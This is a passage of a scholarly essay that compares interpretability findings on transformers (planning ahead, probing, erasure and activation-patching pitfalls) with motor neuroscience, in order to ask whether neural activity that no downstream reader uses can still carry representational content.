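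‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖)

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is zero if everything the first head writes falls in the second head's null space.

In practice, the score was too noisy to identify heads already known to work together. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each writing matrix into its 64 singular components, which each write along one direction, and scored them separately. One or two components then stood out. In one head, the best component scored five standard deviations above that head's average.

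They tested these channels on sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. A late head completes the sentence with "Mary" by copying a name from the text, while earlier heads steer it away from the repeated name. The signal from an earlier head lay mostly along one direction. Shifting the stream one way along this direction made the copying head avoid the first name, and shifting it the other way made the head avoid the second. This happened whichever names were used, so the channel carried a name's position in the list rather than the name itself.

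With longer lists, the copying head needed three such directions, and different regions of this three-dimensional space corresponded to different items. The regions became small and fragmented at around nine or ten items, which may help explain why the model fails on long lists. When the researchers set the signal to the region for the correct item, accuracy on three-item lists rose from 64 to 86 per cent. They had to supply the answer's position, so the gain shows how well the channel can work when it carries the right signal.

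This is stronger evidence of communication than the regression from V1 to V2, because the weights show a connection and the interventions show that it matters. But Merullo and colleagues found no similarly narrow channel into the keys, and they could not apply the query and key scores to models such as Llama, which encode position by rotating queries and keys.

Later work has mostly traced learned features instead of weight components. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, replace each feed-forward layer with a transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to reproduce the layer's output from a few active features at a time. They can then calculate how strongly one feature directly drives another. The calculation is exact only if they hold the attention patterns and normalization scale fixed, so it leaves out any effect a feature has by changing either one.

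### Information stored for later tokens

Later token positions give a transformer something closer to a waiting period. An attention head can read a state when the model produces a much later token, even if that state had no effect on the next token. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a state might be useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes something for future use even though it does not help with the current token. In the "breadcrumbs" case, what the model computes for the current token also happens to help with later ones.

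They separated the two by changing the training signal. Normally, an error on a later token adjusts the computations at earlier positions. In "myopic" training, they blocked this signal, so each position learned only to predict its own next token. Later positions could still read earlier ones, but training no longer rewarded earlier positions for computing something useful to later ones.

Pre-caching was clearly necessary in an artificial task. At each position, a two-layer model received a random number x and a switch. It had to return x when the switch was off and the sum of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers when it was on. The sum is much easier to compute if the model has already calculated each sine at its own position, and probes showed that the normally trained model had done so. When the switch was on 30 per cent of the time, the normally trained model's scaled error was 0.003,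 compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answered zero.

The model pre-cached sines even when the switch was on only 1 per cent of the time. At that rate, the chance that the switch stays off for ten positions in a row is 0.99¹⁰, so about 90 per cent of the stored sines were never needed. Later computation uses states of this type, but it did not use these particular ones, just as nothing uses the plan for a reach that the animal abandons.

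The result was different for ordinary language. A normally trained GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28, and a myopically trained one had a loss of 3.40. A model that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit of earlier positions did not require pre-caching. The gap between normal and myopic training widened in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, those runs started from normally trained models, so some of the gap may come from disrupting what the models had already learned.

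Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identified another source of features that do not help with the current token. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation it learns because it helps at one position also runs at others, where it may be useless. Finding such a feature therefore does not by itself show that the model stores it for later.

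They also found that myopic training had a much larger effect on very small models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 compared with 2.53 for ordinary training. Model size is evidently not the only factor. Simple grammatical features developed almost equally well either way, so the higher loss came from something else.

Rofin and colleagues removed features from Google's Gemma 2 one at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. They also trained linear decoders to predict tokens several positions ahead. These decoders relied more on features that affected the next token than on features that mainly affected later ones. Their success seems to come largely from "breadcrumbs", features that help predict the next token and also carry information about later ones.

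### Planning a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports more direct evidence of preparation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". Features for possible rhyming words became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the feature for one word and added the feature for another, the model ended the line with the new word and changed the words leading up to it.

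Hanna and Ameisen based a definition of planning on this result. Under their definition, a model plans if an internal state representing a future word causes the model to produce both that word and a context in which it fits. The model must read such a plan before the word is due, because the plan has to influence the words that come before it.

Their simplest test asked models what to call someone who handles financial records. The answer is "accountant", so the model must first produce "an" rather than "a". Of five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest produced "an" reliably. Switching off its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and amplifying similar features in the middle-sized models corrected many of their mistakes. The effects were much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so most of the influence passes through those features.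 Later layers at the same position are the first to read the planned word here, and they use it immediately to choose the article.

Rhyming requires a model to plan further ahead, and the evidence that models do this is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but rarely shaped the line to fit it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that probes at the line break predicted the rhyming word, about eight tokens later, far better than similar probes predicted words at that distance in ordinary text. The advantage of probing at the line break rather than at the next position grew with model size. *What's the plan?* (2026) changed the activations rather than only probing them. In 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, adding the average difference between two sets of activations to the residual stream changed both the rhyme and the words before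 it.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about small open models. Across 8,640 generated lines, adding features for a different rhyme at the line break never made the line end with that rhyme. The same features did change the ending when the researchers added them just before the model produced the rhyming word.

The choice of intervention may explain much of the conflict. An average difference between activations can include a plan spread over many directions, whereas *Planning or Improvisation?* used individual transcoder features and acknowledges that these could miss such a plan. Model size may also matter, since the models in that paper were at least a hundred times smaller than its estimate for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The task also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models' internal states held information mainly about the next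 few tokens when the models generated strings from a formal grammar, but about much more distant tokens when they had to find a path through a graph.

Steering at the line break shows that something later responds to the change, but not which components read it. The new signal could affect the choice of the first word of the line, which then constrains the rest, or attention heads could retrieve it directly when the model is about to produce the rhyme. Researchers could separate these routes by keeping the intermediate words fixed and preventing the heads at the end of the line from attending to the line break. If the rhyme still changed, the signal must have reached it through the states at the intermediate positions.

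## Information that can be decoded but is not used

If a probe can recover a property from a network's activity, the activity carries information about that property. But the probe has its own weights, and whatever receives the activity downstream may weight it differently. In the two-neuron example, a probe with weights (1, −1) perfectly recovers the difference between the firing rates, but a muscle with weights (1, 1) does not respond to that difference.

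*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorizing which label goes with which word, without learning the property itself. Researchers check for this with control tasks that give each word a random label. A probe that also does well on these tasks is probably memorizing. Even a probe that passes this check shows only what can be decoded from the activity. To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes.

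### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property and projected BERT's activity onto the null space of the probe's weights, so that the probe no longer worked. They then trained a new probe on the remaining activity and repeated the process until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered activity to BERT's word-prediction layer. The input included the words to be predicted, so BERT mostly had to reproduce them, and it was right 94 per cent of the time before any removal.

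| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

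The probe could decode where phrases start, but removing this information did not make word prediction worse. The result applies only to the word-prediction layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, the same removal lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent.

The result for grammatical roles, such as subject and object, is much harder to interpret. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activity destroys almost everything, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with LEACE, a method that removes all linearly decodable information about a property while changing the activity as little as possible. LEACE removed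 only 41 directions, and word accuracy fell from 94.1 to 86.8 per cent, whereas removing random directions lowered it only to 93.7 per cent. BERT therefore seems to use grammatical roles, but most of the original 87-point drop came from the loss of other information.

### Removing too little

Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a network does not use information that it does use. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a network that stores a value y twice, as (y, y). If a probe uses the first copy and the researcher deletes that copy, the activity becomes (0, y). If the network reads the second copy, its output does not change, so y appears to be unused.

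Jiang tested this in models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. After Jiang deleted one probe direction, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. In one pretrained model, deleting the direction lowered task accuracy by only 0.02 per cent, which would usually count as evidence that the model did not use the information. When Jiang kept removing directions until no linear probe beat chance, two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their accuracy. Removing random subspaces of the same size lowered accuracy by less than 3 per cent.

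There is some disagreement about retraining the probe. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) argues that researchers should not train the checking probe on altered activity, because the model is frozen and cannot learn to recover what they removed. This is a good reason not to assume the model can use everything a new probe finds. But in Jiang's example, the model was already using the second copy, so it needs no retraining.

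Information erased completely at one layer may become decodable again later in the model. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent. A probe's R-squared fell from 0.90 to zero, but after the next attention step the measure was nearly as decodable as without the erasure. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), replacing a model's internal state at any single layer changed none of 456 actions, while replacing it at all layers always changed the action. A null result at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use the information.

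### Correct information behind wrong answers

Researchers can also look for unused information in a model's errors, because a model may give the wrong answer even though its activity contains the right one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final-layer activity of a model that had chosen the wrong candidate. The probe found the right candidate 74 per cent of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. Only normalization and the unembedding follow the final layer, so no later layer could use this information. It may have raised the right answer's score, but not enough for the model to choose it.

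Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often two models that answer questions about images encode the correct information when they answer wrongly. When a model got the colour of a traffic light wrong, for example, they used a probe to check whether the image activity contained evidence of both the object and its true colour. They estimated that such evidence was present in 84 per cent of errors by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70 per cent of errors by Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

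The probe can itself be wrong, so they also calculated a lower bound:

1 − (share of errors where the probe finds no evidence) / (the same share with the evidence obscured)

If the probe finds no evidence in 20 per cent of errors, and this figure rises to 90 per cent when the researchers obscure the object, the bound is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or 78 per cent. The bounds for the two models were 77.5 and 61 per cent. These bounds hold only if the probe detects missing evidence at least as reliably in ordinary images as in obscured ones.

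A further experiment gives more direct support. Increasing the models' attention to the relevant object corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not. This suggests that the models could have used the information, but it does not show that the information had no effect on their original answers. It may have been outweighed by something else.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report an even larger gap in a medical task. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 45 per cent of hazardous cases, while a probe scored 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. However, a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of each case would score about 0.83, so some of the apparent medical knowledge may be sensitivity to writing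 style.

### What the probe reads and what the model reads

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared decodable information with used information more directly. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used an existing probe for truth. With a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activity as a sum of a few learned features, they ranked features by how closely they matched the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

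Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. The probe-only features changed the probe's output much more than the shared ones did.

The contrast arises partly because the researchers chose the shared features for their influence on the answer. It was also smaller on held-out statements, at 12 against 8.5 per cent. Some of the probe-specific features may have been inactive most of the time. When the researchers chose features by both their activity and the probe's weights, removing them flipped 17.6 per cent of answers. So the probe combined features that the model used with others that had little effect.

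Whether a network uses decodable information can also depend on the layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, activity at the objects' positions affected the answer, although a probe could barely decode the count from it. In the final layer, a probe could easily decode the count at those positions, but the activity there no longer affected the answer. The study suggests that attention had by then stopped carrying information from those positions to the position that produces the answer.

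### Creating an effect through a dormant direction

An experiment can also make unused information look useful. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x.

The first unit is causally disconnected. It varies with the input, but its output weight is zero, so changing it never affects the output. The second unit is dormant. It would affect the output if it changed, but it is zero for every input. Only the third unit carries the input to the output.

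In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on one input but replaces part of its activity with activity from another input. To patch along a direction v of length 1, the researcher changes the original activity a, using activity a′ from the other input, to

a + (v·a′ − v·a)v

Suppose the original input is 1, giving (1, 0, 1), and the other input is 3, giving (3, 0, 3).

| Direction patched | Activity afterwards | Output |
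|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), disconnected | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0), dormant | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0), both together | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| (0, 0, 1), normal route | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0) gives exactly the output for an input of 3. The disconnected unit's activation differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the dormant unit. The dormant unit then changes the output, which it never does in normal operation. A researcher might wrongly conclude from the matching output that the network normally uses this direction to pass on its input.

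### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the smallest GPT-2, on a task in which John gives something to Mary. They trained a direction so that patching along it would make the model act as if the two names had swapped places. One such direction was in the hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task.

That layer has 3,072 hidden neurons and writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so its output matrix has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions. Nothing else reads these neurons, so activity in that null space is never read. By contrast, Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream at this point that was unread by all later components.

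The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model on average preferred the wrong name. For the residual stream, "null" means null for the queries of the three main heads that copy the name.

| Patch | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Without its null part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
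| Null part only | 0% | 13.9% |
| All activity at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on the null part, although patching that part alone did nothing. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, the learned direction worked almost as well without its null part. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the feed-forward layer's weights with random ones, which suggests that such directions do not depend on what the layer has learned.

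A similar pattern appeared when a larger GPT-2 model recalled facts. A patch could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but it stopped working without its null part. This may explain why researchers can sometimes change a fact by editing a layer that does not appear to store it.

### The dispute over the "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these effects illusions. They point out that one can describe the three-unit network as computing x − x + x. The first two units' activity, (x, 0), is the sum of (x/2, x/2) and (x/2, −x/2), which contribute x and −x to the output. On this description, patching along (1, 1, 0) changes one of two contributions that normally cancel, and so reveals something real about the network.

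Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in their small network depend on the choice of axes. They think hidden cancellation is less plausible in GPT-2. By their argument, similar directions should exist in almost any feed-forward layer between two components that exchange information, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the computation.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion, which removes a direction's null part, wrongly rejects the third unit. They calculate that patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 5 along the whole direction but only 1.8 along its row-space part. However, the patching formula requires rescaling that part to length 1, which they did not do. With rescaling, the output is 5. The test still fails to separate the two routes, because the row-space part of (1, 1, 0) also keeps its full effect. The small network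 has only one output, so its row space has one dimension, and any direction with a nonzero part in that space gives the same result. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer's row space has up to 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is small. The feed-forward patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They note that the preference measure can fall by half when the correct answer's probability drops only from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components normally share the task, so a large contribution from one component matters even if it is not enough to change the answer by itself.

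Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained on one pair of facts, so the training could produce one that gives the second answer whatever the question. This makes the experiment poor evidence about how the model stores facts, but it also supports Makelov and colleagues' warning that a patch can succeed without locating a fact. Wu and colleagues found much the same difference between locations in their own experiments on names. Patches produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in the residual stream and 4 per cent of the time in the feed-forward layer.

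### Finding features by their effect on output

Sparse autoencoders usually learn features that reconstruct a network's activity, whether or not the network uses those features. Suppose the three hidden units are instead (z, 0, x), where z and x are independent and have variances of 9 and 1, and the output weights are still (0, 2, 1). An autoencoder that can learn only one feature would reconstruct the activity best by keeping z, which accounts for 90 per cent of the variance but does not affect the output. Keeping x would reproduce the output exactly, although x accounts for only 10 per cent of the variance.

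Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders to preserve the model's output. They replaced the original activity with the autoencoder's version, ran the remaining layers, and minimized the difference between the new and original token probabilities. These autoencoders preserved more of the model's performance than standard ones, with fewer features in total and fewer active at once. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, argues that using this training only for a short final stage is enough.

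An autoencoder can match the network's output through a dormant route. In the example, it could replace (z, 0, x) with (0, x/2, 0), which uses the normally inactive second unit but still gives the output x. Measuring the reconstruction error as well would reveal the difference. A useful feature should preserve the output and stay close to activity that the network actually produces.

### Implications for brain stimulation

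Many ways of changing a network's activity take it outside its normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found this for three common methods in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They also built a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes of input changed the classification by activating a unit that was inactive for every natural input.

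Brain stimulation could mislead experimenters in the same way. In the two-neuron example, preparation for different reaches might move the rates between (10, 20) and (20, 10), which is null for the muscle because the sum stays at 30. If an electrode adds 10 to both rates, the sum rises to 50 and the muscle may contract. This would show that the neurons can drive the muscle, but not that preparation normally does so. Darlington and Lisberger's explanation of stimulated eye movements relies on the same distinction.

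A better test would record the patterns that occur naturally and then shift the neurons' activity from one pattern to another, for example from (10, 20) to (20, 10). If the muscle stayed still but the animal then made the other reach, the experiment would show that the difference between the patterns was null for the muscle during the wait and affected the movement later.

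## What the cases imply for content fixed by readers

Shifting a waiting animal's activity from one preparatory pattern to another could show what the difference between the patterns does, but it would leave open whether that difference means anything during the wait, when no muscle responds to it. On the readout-relative view, the difference means something only if a reader uses it, so the answer depends on which readers count and when.

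### Theories that start from use

The view comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain content partly by function. Their defenders usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Ruth Millikan's "Biosemantics" (1989) argues that how a system uses a representation, rather than how the representation came about, fixes its content. DeLancey's lecture notes, *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, give one of her reasons. Very cautious animals give warning signals when no danger is present, so a signal can mean danger without being a reliable sign of it.

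*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) illustrates its theory with the honeybee's dance. A bee that has found nectar dances, and other bees fly off in a direction and for a distance that match the dance. Two seconds of vertical waggling might mean that there is nectar 400 metres away towards the sun, because that is the condition under which flights prompted by this dance helped earlier colonies to survive. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) treats the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in the same way. The behaviour of the monkeys that hear a call determines what would make it true.

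Motor commands don't report anything, so they need a different kind of content. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* distinguishes descriptive representations, which are supposed to match the world, from directive ones, such as the motor command "Contract to 30", whose readers are supposed to make the world match them.

Shea's account doesn't rely on a special reader. He doubts that one can identify a single subsystem in the brain that turns representations into behaviour, because the wiring runs forwards, backwards and sideways. He asks which correlations most directly explain how a system performs a task that evolution, learning or its own survival has stabilized. Certain cells in a frog's eye fire at small dark things, but that helps the frog eat only because small dark things tend to be flies. The correlation with food explains the frog's success more directly, so on Shea's account the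 cells represent food. Use still matters, because a correlation that makes no difference inside the system can't explain how the system performs its task.

### States that share a content

The simple readout-relative view has an exact consequence. Suppose a reader responds to activity x with Wx, and content depends only on that response, so that c(x) = g(Wx) for some function g. If Wv = 0, then

c(x + v) = g(Wx + Wv) = g(Wx) = c(x)

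The set of all such v is called the kernel or null space of W, written ker W. Content therefore belongs to the whole set x + ker W, not to x. For the muscle with weights (1, 1), one such set contains every pair of rates that adds up to 30.

How a pattern splits into a row-space part and a null part depends on the units, so we can't use that split to say that the first part carries the content and the second carries none. For the pattern (10, 20), the row-space part is (15, 15). If we count the first neuron's spikes per half second instead of per second, its rate becomes 5 and its weight becomes 2. The row-space part is then (12, 6), or (24, 6) in the original units. Both (15, 15) and (24, 6) add up to 30, and nothing about the neurons or the muscle favours either. The set of patterns that add up to 30 is the same in any units.

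With two readers, two states share all their content only if their difference lies in the kernels of both. Reading the state's effect at a later moment is like adding another reader. In the earlier example with the variables p and q, the muscle reads p, and after a quarter of a cycle (100 milliseconds) p takes the value that q had at the start. The starting states (0, 10) and (0, −10) therefore have the same content for the muscle at time zero and opposite contents 100 milliseconds later. The states (5, 10) and (−5, 10) have opposite contents at time zero and the same content 100 milliseconds later.

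Real readers are often nonlinear, which changes the shape of the sets of patterns that share a content. If a muscle contracts only when its input is above 35, all patterns that give it less input share a content. On the gain account of eye pursuit, all settings of the gain share a content until something moves.

### From no reader to no content

The argument against preparatory content is short:

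- Two states differ in content only if some reader responds to them differently.
- While a monkey waits, its activity before a leftward reach and its activity before a rightward one differ only by a null vector for the muscles.
- The muscles are the only readers that count.
- So the two states have the same content.

The two states can't mean "left" in one case and "right" in the other to the muscles, but both could still mean "stay still".

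The claim about null vectors is only roughly true, since the 2014 arm experiment found some preparatory tuning in output-potent dimensions. But the weakest step in the argument is the claim that only the muscles count as readers, and most defenders of preparatory content begin by disputing it.

### A later reader

Readers often respond to a representation only after a delay. Bees fly after the dance, for example, but the dance is taken to have meaning before they take off. Shea discusses a similar delay within the brain, in Rafal Bogacz's model of decision-making. Frontal cortex and deeper areas repeatedly calculate how likely each available action is to be the best one, combining earlier results with new sensory evidence, until one of the values crosses a threshold. On Shea's account, the values have content on every pass, although only the last pass leads to an action. By the same reasoning,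 preparatory activity could be a directive to make a particular reach, which the muscles carry out later.

On teleosemantic accounts, a state's content depends on the function of states of its kind, so a state can have content even if nothing reads it. A monkey's alarm call means danger even when no other monkey is in earshot, because calls of that kind have the function of changing what hearers do. Likewise, the activity that plans a reach can mean "left" even if the reach is abandoned, because activity of the same kind has produced reaches before. The same reasoning applies to the sines that a small transformer stored in advance and mostly never needed. If content required an actual later reader, whether the monkey's activity meant "left" would depend on whether the experimenter cancelled the trial a second later.

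This works, but it makes content depend on the history of a kind of pattern instead of on a later reader, so we also need a way to decide which kind a new pattern belongs to. Shea has a partial answer. If activity in some brain area rises with the number of objects an animal sees, the level for seven can represent seven even if the animal learned only with other numbers, because it fits the same systematic relation. A plan for a reach the monkey has never made could get its content this way.

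A later effect is also cheap. A monkey's blood sugar now will affect its muscles later, and it isn't a plan.

### Another reader at the same time

Activity that is null for the muscles may already be affecting something else. Shea allows one state to have two contents if the system uses it in two ways. His simplest example is the worm *C. elegans*. Pressure at the front of its body triggers a balancing reflex, which would interfere whenever the worm pushed forward, so the command to move forward also cancels the reflex. The command means "move forward" to the motor system and roughly "the worm is moving forward" to the balancing system.

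Preparatory activity may have present readers too, since spinal interneurons change their firing during the delay before movement. But a different reader can give the plan the wrong content. If the only present reader of a reach plan were the system that adjusts the muscles' stretch sensors, the plan might mean "make this sensor less sensitive" rather than "reach left".

There are also too many candidate readers, since nearly any pattern in motor cortex has some immediate effect within the same area. If every cell that receives an input counts as a reader, almost everything in a brain has content.

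Some philosophers therefore require more than an effect for a signal to have content. When blood becomes too concentrated, the brain releases the hormone vasopressin, which makes the kidneys retain water. We can fully explain this causal process without calling the hormone a message. The stricter theories require either a reader that can respond flexibly or a separation between the mechanism that registers a state and the one that produces the behaviour. A single muscle meets neither requirement, nor does a cursor decoder. If the stricter theories are right, even output-potent activity has no content for a muscle taken alone, and the real reader is the animal or some large part of it. I find it hard to see how to apply such a test halfway down the motor system, where almost every part both registers states and helps produce behaviour.

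### Correlation without use

One could drop readers and let correlation fix content. The measure is mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines as

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose a monkey is equally likely to reach left or right, and two of its neurons fire at rates of 10 and 20 before a left reach and 20 and 10 before a right reach. Knowing both rates removes all the uncertainty about the reach, which is 1 bit. Knowing only their sum removes none, because it is 30 in both cases. On the correlational view, the plan has content during the wait regardless of what the muscles do, which matches how neuroscientists treat the plan when they decode it.

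Correlation is too common to be sufficient for representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age though no system uses that information, and argues that representation also requires later processing that is sensitive to what the state is about. Yetman makes a similar point with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing a traveller does with the map depends on that information.

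Mutual information is also symmetric, so a reach carries as much information about the plan as the plan carries about the reach. But nobody thinks the moving arm represents the earlier firing. Something other than mutual information has to explain why the plan represents the reach and not the reverse, and use is the obvious candidate.

### Readers that could exist

Perhaps activity has content as long as something could use the information it carries. The best case for this is an experiment by Mante and colleagues (2013). Monkeys watched a cloud of moving red and green dots, and a cue told them whether to report the main colour or the main direction of motion. When the task was motion, information about colour persisted in prefrontal cortex but had little or no effect on the choice. Shea argues that the activity still represents colour, because the same states drive the choice when the cue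 changes.

Without some limit on which readers count, though, a possible reader is as easy to find as a correlation. No nonzero direction v is null for every possible reader, because a reader with weights vᵀ responds to v with vᵀv, the squared length of v, which is positive.

Yetman requires that a system be able to exploit the information, but leaves open which theory of ability should define "able", and most of the disagreement is about that definition. Mante's experiments with monkeys suggest where to draw the line. The monkeys already had a route from colour to choice, learned through rewards, that a cue could open within a trial. The closed gate in the earlier model of preparation is similar. A causally disconnected unit has no such route, and giving it one would mean building a different network.

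### A cause that represents nothing

In 2010, Churchland and colleagues suggested that researchers stop asking which feature of movement preparatory activity represents. On their initial-state account, preparatory activity is related to the direction or distance of a reach only through the activity that follows. This would explain why decades of work had linked preparation to many features of movement without finding a primary one. It also removes the puzzle about null activity, because preparatory activity can cause later activity without having a reader.

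They did not claim to have ruled out representation, since preparatory activity might represent features of the reach that nobody had thought to measure. They also noted that the two views could both be true. If preparatory activity represents the endpoint of a reach and later activity represents muscle commands, some dynamics must still turn one into the other.

The purely causal account leaves out success. It explains how a pattern of firing leads to a movement of the arm, but the monkey gets its juice because the movement fits the target and the barriers on the screen. Shea argues for keeping content because this fit needs explaining too. A monkey that has learned the task through rewards has preparatory states that correlate with the reach each display calls for, and that correlation helps to explain why the reaches succeed. If so, preparatory activity can be both part of a causal mechanism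 and a directive representation.

### The cases side by side

The table applies the views to five cases. The "possible reader" column counts only readers that the existing system could switch to.

| Case | Reader now | Reader later | Verdict if a reader is required | If a possible reader is enough | If correlation is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation for a reach | Other cells, not the muscles | The muscles | Content, if later readers count | Content | Content |
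| Pattern that only the second decoder reads, before the swap | None that moves the cursor | The cursor, after the swap | None about the cursor yet | Depends on whether the experimenter is part of the system | Content, if it varies with the monkey's aim |
| Right arm's signals | Right arm's muscles, not the left's | The same | Content for the right arm only | Content for the right arm | Content, with no reader specified |
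| Massive activations | Attention keys and normalization | The same, in later layers | At most a marker of position | The same | Almost none about the text |
| Causally disconnected direction | None | None | None | None | Content |

Preparatory activity has content on every view in the table. It would lack content only if present muscles were its only readers or if the purely causal account were right. The disconnected direction is the clearest test of whether correlation is enough for content, because a probe can read it perfectly but the network never reads it.

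Theories that require a reader differ on when a pattern acquires content after the decoder is swapped. On the simple view, the pattern acquires content about the cursor as soon as the experimenter loads the new weights, although no neuron has changed. On theories based on history, it comes to stand for a cursor movement only as the monkey learns, because just after the swap the pattern moves the cursor but no reward has yet depended on its doing so. The monkeys learned by associating familiar patterns with new movements.

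Massive activations present the opposite problem, because they have readers but carry little information. They are nearly constant from text to text, and a constant carries no information about anything else (if H(X) = 0, then I(X, Y) = 0). They do differ between the first token and the rest, so they might mark a position, but it seems more natural to call them part of the model's mechanism.

For the two arms, the table relies on Ames and Churchland's proposal. The activity in the hemisphere that isn't driving the arm has no known reader, so its content is unknown too.

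### Testing for use in language models

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns ideas of this kind into tests for neural networks. Harding splits a model at one layer. The layers below produce an activation vector, such as the residual stream at one position, and the layers above are its reader. The activations represent a property, such as a word's part of speech, if they carry information about it, if the model uses that information for its task, and if they could misrepresent it.

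Harding's example of misrepresentation is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. That would require some state to have stood for "verb" and the later layers to have processed the word as a verb.

To test whether a model uses some information, a researcher removes it from the activations in the form that later layers decode and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. A direction that is null for all the layers above fails this test, however well a probe reads it, because removing it doesn't change the output. BERT's information about where phrases start failed a similar test, at least for the word-prediction layer.

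Yetman accepts much of this but objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. Someone with a map of Toronto can use it to get from any point to any other, and it would be odd to say they have a different representation for each trip. With Mante's monkeys, Harding would count activity about colour as a representation relative to the colour task but not the motion task, whereas Yetman considers colour-related behaviour in general.

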